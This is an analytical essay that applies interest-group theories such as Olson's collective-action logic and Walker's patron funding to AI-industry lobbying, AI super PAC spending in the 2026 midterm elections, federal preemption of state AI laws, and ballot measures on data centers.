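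The political scientist Susanne Lohmann argues in *An Information Rationale for the Power of Special Interests* (1998) that attention matters because politicians improve their chances of re-election by favouring the groups that are better able to watch what they do. A developer knows which clause of a bill would cost it $50 million and who voted for it, while most voters know neither. In *Representative Government and Special Interest Politics* (2003), Lohmann calls unequal information the driving force of special-interest politics. In her account, every citizen belongs to a small group that receives favours. Citizens know precisely what their own group gets, but have only a vague idea of what other groups' favours cost them.

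Lohmann's account still draws on Olson's logic. Watching politicians takes time, and everybody benefits when someone else does it, so the 1998 article uses free riding to explain why small groups watch more closely. But the account suggests a different remedy. If the public loses because it cannot see what politicians are doing, a reporter who publishes a draft bill, or a rule that makes companies disclose their lobbying, may help the public even if nobody organizes millions of people.

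Trumbull's *Strength in Numbers* (2012) challenges Olson more directly. He argues that the main difficulty in influencing policy is convincing legislators that a demand is legitimate, and that organizing is secondary. Consumers overcome this through "legitimacy coalitions" of activists, regulators and sympathetic companies, which form around a broad public purpose such as protecting people from harm or giving them access to a product. His cases include farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States, where he finds that industry had less power than people commonly think.

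These cases show that diffuse interests can win, but not how often they do. The coalitions also resemble Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, except that Trumbull thinks well of them. An Olsonian would add that the companies and agencies in them are small groups with their own reasons to take part. AI companies can use the same method by presenting a light rule as a way to give everyone cheap access to medical or legal advice, while their critics present a strict one as protection for children. If Trumbull is right, the outcome will depend partly on which story legislators find more convincing, and companies cannot secure that with money alone.

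Even a popular cause has to get through Congress. A large study of American lobbying by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, as described in a Cato Institute review, found that policy usually stays the same but occasionally changes a great deal. It also found that business is not a unified force and that a side's resources have little relation to the outcome. These findings count against the view that the richest companies get the laws they want. Gridlock still helps a company that wants no new rules, but it hurts one that wants preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, because preemption requires Congress to act.

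### Who pays for the public's lobbyists?

The United States has many organizations that claim to speak for large and scattered groups. To learn how they survive, the political scientist Jack Walker surveyed associations concerned with national policy, leaving out trade unions and individual companies, and received 564 usable replies. Walker (1983) reports in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* that 89% of citizen groups, which anyone could join whatever their occupation, had outside financial help to get started, compared with 34% of groups from profit-making industries and professions.

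The difference persisted after the groups were running. In 1980 the average citizen group got 36% of its income from dues and 43% from foundations, wealthy individuals, government agencies and other outsiders. The average profit-sector group got 77% from dues and 3% from outsiders.

Selective incentives do not explain these citizen groups. Insurance commissions and services to individuals brought in about 1% of their income. The American Association of Retired Persons and its sister organization for teachers were an exception. Their combined membership grew from about 750,000 in 1965 to 13 million in 1979, and Walker credits their insurance, discounts and tours for the growth. Half of the citizen groups in the survey had started since 1960, although the survey could not count groups that had closed.

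This is consistent with Olson's theory. In the earlier example, a hundred million users would each gain $10 from a rule, but they do nothing because a campaign costs $50 million. If the group also includes a philanthropist to whom the rule is worth $60 million, she will pay for the campaign alone, and the group is now privileged by Olson's definition. The other users still give nothing, as he would predict.

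If the rule is worth $60 million to her because it would protect a business she owns, Olson's theory easily explains her gift. If she simply wants to spare other people harm, the definition fits only because it counts her concern for them as a benefit to herself. Olson recognized that counting such concern as a benefit would make his theory impossible to contradict. Walker's finding therefore doesn't contradict Olson's account of small contributors, but it undermines the prediction that a latent group without selective incentives will have no lobby.

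Money is only part of what a new group needs. Nownes and Neeley (1996), in *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization*, surveyed the founders of public interest groups and found that most had not acted at a patron's request. Many were responding to a particular event. Free riding was not a problem for most groups at the start, when the founder and a few friends did the work. These findings are compatible with Walker's figures if founders usually have the idea first and then look for a patron.

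Groups that depend on patrons can collapse when a patron withdraws, a risk that trade associations mostly avoid. In the 1960s Students for a Democratic Society, a radical group, got most of its income from United Auto Workers grants. The union stopped paying as the students grew more extreme, and the group's staff and central organization collapsed almost immediately. Patrons also tend to support people who agree with them. In Walker's survey, 46% of groups with government money wanted more government intervention in society, compared with 21% of those without it. A group that speaks for the public on AI may therefore reflect what its donors fear most, which could be human extinction when most voters are more worried about their jobs.

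Governments can be patrons too. More than half of the groups for the elderly in the survey formed after 1965, the year Congress created Medicare, so the law helped create its own lobby. Callander's proposal for an early AI agency may therefore have a further advantage, because the agency could pay citizen groups to take part in its hearings. But a later administration could cut off the money, as Walker thought the Reagan administration was doing to groups it opposed.

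### Professions and industries that AI threatens

AI companies also face opponents who organized long ago. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball expects AI to threaten schools and universities, healthcare, financial services, lawyers, media companies and many other white-collar professions, which he counts among the most powerful interest groups in American politics. He cites a Nevada Senate bill as his example of compulsory professional review. By contrast, he says, technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

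Olson's later book, *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), helps explain why these groups might resist. It argues that stable countries accumulate small, well-organized groups that care more about their share of the economy than about its growth. Olson called them distributional coalitions and thought they slow the adoption of new technology. By this account, West Germany and Japan grew quickly after the Second World War partly because defeat had eliminated many of their coalitions.

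Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* (2026) applies the book to German tax consultants, who profit from a tax code so complicated that people need help with it. If AI can prepare a tax return for a fraction of their fee, the consultants will lose income and have less to spend on opposing a simpler code. But they can foresee this. According to the essay, they will probably lobby first for a rule that a certified human must approve any AI-prepared return before it is valid, and defend the rule on privacy or liability grounds.

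In conflicts with doctors, teachers and lawyers, AI companies are the challengers, and their customers are the diffuse interest that stands to lose. The theory people use to predict that the companies will dominate also predicts that these professions will resist them fiercely. This is consistent with Olson's argument, since he used doctors and lawyers as examples of groups with strong selective incentives. But it weakens the inference that AI companies will win because they will organize, since their opponents have organized too. These professions also have members in every electoral district, which gives them numbers and coverage, two of Callander's sources of power that a developer with a few thousand employees lacks.

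These groups are unreliable allies for the public, though. Ball and Econlib both warn that they could deprive people of cheaper and better services. A rule requiring a lawyer to approve every AI-drafted contract protects lawyers' fees, and perhaps some clients, but doesn't stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. AI companies can also buy off some of their opponents one at a time. A newspaper that wants payment for its articles may stop lobbying once a developer pays for a licence, even if the developer's models are no safer.

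## Where the views part, and what the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows

American politics since 2025 tests these arguments. AI companies and their investors have spent record sums on lobbying and funded rival campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections, while much of the public has turned against the industry's building plans. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed having AI data centers built in their area.

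### Do AI companies act as one group?

People who expect the companies to dominate often treat them as a bloc that wants looser rules. Critics of this view expect rivals to fight over any rule that hurts some of them more than others. In the 2026 elections, the industry's money went to both sides.

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also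 among its biggest donors.

Public First's best-known backer is Anthropic, which announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit in February 2026 (WYSU, 2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections, although the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Anthropic's gift may still increase campaign spending, because the nonprofit can use it for policy work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

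A few donors have provided most of the money, as Olson would expect. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised $140 million by April. Andreessen and Horowitz's $50 million is more than a third of that. A start-up that would benefit from a national rulebook can leave these donors to pay for it, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

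But self-interest alone may not explain gifts of this size. Suppose that a donor has $10 billion invested in AI and that a national rulebook would raise its value by 1%, or $100 million. A $25 million gift pays for itself only if it raises the chance of getting the rulebook by at least 25 percentage points. Either the donors have far more at stake than this, or they think donations are very effective, or they also give out of conviction.

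Olson's theory explains the split between the two networks less well. Anthropic funded the opposition to Leading the Future rather than free riding on its campaign. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for safer AI, told the watchdog Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation," but that overlooks the money behind Public First. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the industry's political spending, told WYSU that the conflict between the networks mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

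The companies do agree on some things. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, compares what they asked for in early 2025, when the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all wanted faster permits for data centers and their power supplies. Only Meta asked the government to promote open models, which anyone can download and modify, and Meta had the most invested in them. The companies seem to form one group on some policies and several on others, so a prediction about "the AI industry" has to be about a specific policy.

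Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic supports regulation out of conviction or to burden its rivals. A good test would be whether it supported a bill that would cost it more than OpenAI. Lobbying reports are little help because they list the bills a company lobbied on but need not state which side it took.

### Do resources become influence over officials?

The lobbying figures leave little doubt that the companies are organized. Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 3,570 people who lobbied on AI that year, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports, from official filings, that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on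 lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier.

Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). But that sum covers everything Meta lobbies on. Dinesh found that only 11 of the 43 bills on which Meta lobbied in 2024 mentioned AI or a related term in their titles, while all the bills on which OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied did.

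These are small sums for such companies. Campaign Legal Center puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. A rule that changed the value of either by a hundredth of 1% would be worth about $100 million to it, about 13 times what the three companies spent in the quarter. Each company can therefore afford to lobby without waiting for the others, as in Olson's privileged group. But if another million dollars reliably bought a favorable law, they would presumably spend much more. Perhaps extra lobbying achieves little, or perhaps the companies' expertise gives them influence they don't need to buy.

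One theory, information capture, holds that companies turn expertise into power by submitting so much technical material that they gain control over an agency's decisions. If AI companies were doing this through public comments, their comments should contain more evidence than anyone else's. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They gathered comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, removed form letters and anything under two pages, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

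Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, but they cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a civil society organization's comment of the same length cited about nine, or 2.3 times as many. The figure for universities was similar. Businesses were also no more likely than other organizations to cite their own work. This counts against the idea that companies capture agencies through comments alone, because other groups gave the same officials more documented evidence.

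It does not show that those officials were persuaded. Many of the 40 proposals and requests have not led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not measure the comments' effect. A company can also describe unpublished test results without citing anything, and those results may be more useful to an agency than nine published articles. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses and relied more on law and government documents. Comments are also the most public channel of influence, and the experts in Wei's study put more weight on agenda-setting and private lobbying.

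### The fight over state AI laws

Preemption of state AI laws is a better test, because several companies publicly asked for it and the results are visible. In their comments on the Action Plan, Amazon and Google asked the federal government to override what they called a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI wanted it to preempt state rules on the security of advanced models, and cited as an example California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

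Congress then considered putting preemption into the tax and spending law of July 2025. Preemption was a dominant subject of AI lobbying that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Later that month the Action Plan proposed cutting federal funding for states with "burdensome" AI rules. Dinesh calls this preemption in practice, which overstates it, since a state willing to lose the money can keep its laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

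The companies kept pushing for preemption. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the central demand behind the industry's election spending. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that Trump has also pressed for preemption, while the states have led on AI regulation for three years. In November 2026 Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national rulebook.

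The companies have had the president's support for well over a year but still do not have the law. People who expect them to dominate can cite the White House's support as evidence, while their critics can cite the outcome in the Senate. Both results would be expected if persuading one administration is easier than assembling a majority in Congress.

The administration may have wanted deregulation anyway, so even its support does not prove that the companies influenced it. Dinesh argues that the similarities between the Action Plan and the companies' comments are no coincidence, because agencies must consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies to binding regulations, not to a plan like this, and officials can consider a comment and reject it. Dinesh has better evidence on permits. The plan included both of Meta's recommendations, including a nationwide permit for data centers,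 and officials are less likely to have thought of such a specific measure by themselves. But the plan also called for stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips, although Google, OpenAI and Meta had all argued for looser controls.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, warn against inferring capture from a match between a policy and an industry's wishes. The industry and the public may simply want the same thing, or officials may have good reasons to give weight to certain features of an industry. Carpenter and Moss's introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) compares such evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. It gives investigators a reason to look at the son but not to convict him. For a finding of capture, Carpenter and Moss want:

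- an account of the public interest that is specific enough to be proved wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

On preemption, the companies' public requests and lobbying satisfy much of the third requirement, but nobody has shown how much of the administration's policy they caused. The first requirement is also in dispute. One national rule might spare small companies the cost of complying with 50 different ones, or it might remove the only binding safeguards Americans have. Drafts and emails showing when the companies' wording entered the Action Plan would help establish causation, as would a case in which the administration opposed the companies at first and changed its mind after they lobbied.

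### Does a hostile public stay unorganized?

Olson's theory suggests that people who are mildly worried about AI will mostly leave opposing it to others. Critics reply that politicians may still fear how these people will vote, and that a few activists or donors can act on these voters' behalf. Both sides can cite evidence from the 2026 midterms.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Molly White's tracker, cited in Stan's report on the results. The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Bores lost, although Public First spent about $15 million to support him.

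A donor who wanted to frighten legislators could be pleased with that result. But the side that spent almost twice as much lost, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. He supports a moratorium on data centers, which Bores does not. An article on the advocacy group Encode's website quotes a commentator, Ball, who thought it reasonable to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. The network removed an opponent but did not obviously get a friendlier member of Congress.

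In November the industry's candidate lost the competitive general election race on which it had spent the most. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Her defeat may not be a verdict on AI, since Republican candidates may have been hurt more by their party than by their donors. In a count of the closest races by the magazine *Fortune*, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those whom the pro-safety network supported.

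Published totals for the AI industry's election spending differ widely, mostly because they cover different dates and kinds of money. For instance, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) combines AI and cryptocurrency spending.

| Amount | What it covers | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $140 million | Money raised by Leading the Future and its affiliates | April | Axios |
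| $107 million | Money raised by AI super PACs | August | Chenoweth |
| $55.5 million | AI super PACs' spending on federal races | August | Chenoweth |
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors | September | Campaign Legal Center |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on primaries | October | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on House and Senate seats | November | Stan |
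| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs' spending | November | White |

White attributes $170 million of the last figure to cryptocurrency, leaving about $80 million for AI, which agrees with Stan's total. The figures for federal races exclude what the super PACs spent on state elections. The sums raised exceed the sums spent partly because the networks kept money in reserve. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

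Win rates are even less informative than totals, because donors often back candidates who would win anyway, hoping to earn their goodwill. At one point in the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. White shows how misleading such a rate can be with figures for Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

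The AI networks also avoided close races in the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The final share was probably a little higher, since the South Carolina money alone was 6% of the $79 million. The campaign finance experts Sledge interviewed thought the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. If they were right, a largely unorganized public changed what well-organized donors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

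Election results can miss influence that works through fear. A legislator who drops an AI bill because he fears what happened to Bores attracts no hostile spending, so he never appears in these figures. White thinks that much of the cryptocurrency super PACs' power in Congress comes from this sort of fear, and that their defeats have weakened it. The same may be true of the AI networks, which follow a similar strategy. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) shows that Leading the Future still had $31 million in July with which to threaten legislators. Researchers could measure the effect by checking whether legislators who face a serious primary challenge abandon AI bills more often than similar colleagues who don't. They would have to allow for Public First, whose money might embolden some of the same legislators.

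The industry did much worse when voters decided directly. Stan reports that on the same day in November, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. This is the clearest case of the public defeating the industry, and the results didn't depend on candidates' personalities.

But this evidence only partly contradicts Olson's theory. A data center can make noise, strain the water supply and raise electricity bills, and its neighbors are affected most. Suppose that 200 households near a planned site each expect to lose $20,000 in home value. Together they have $4 million at stake, and they are few enough to meet in a school hall. They are much closer to an intermediate group than to a latent one, so Olson's theory allows that they may organize.

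Voting also takes less effort than organizing. Someone who is already voting for a senator needs only a few more seconds to vote on a data center. Free riding would save her almost no effort, so even a mild dislike of the project is reason enough to vote against it. To change a federal safety rule, she might have to follow the issue for years and give money or time to a campaign, because the United States has no national referendum where she could vote on it directly.

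Similarly, many people will take the easy step of writing a short public comment, but these often give officials little to work with. Tran and colleagues initially collected 13,698 comments, and at least 8,327 of them were short ones from individuals. The researchers excluded these because earlier work suggested that such short comments rarely contain much substance.

A statewide vote on safety tests or developers' liability would be a harder test of Olson's theory than the data center measures, because no neighborhood would bear most of the harm. If a few wealthy donors paid to put the question on the ballot, that would support Walker's account of patrons. If thousands of small gifts paid for it instead, without selective incentives, that would be much harder to explain with Olson's theory.
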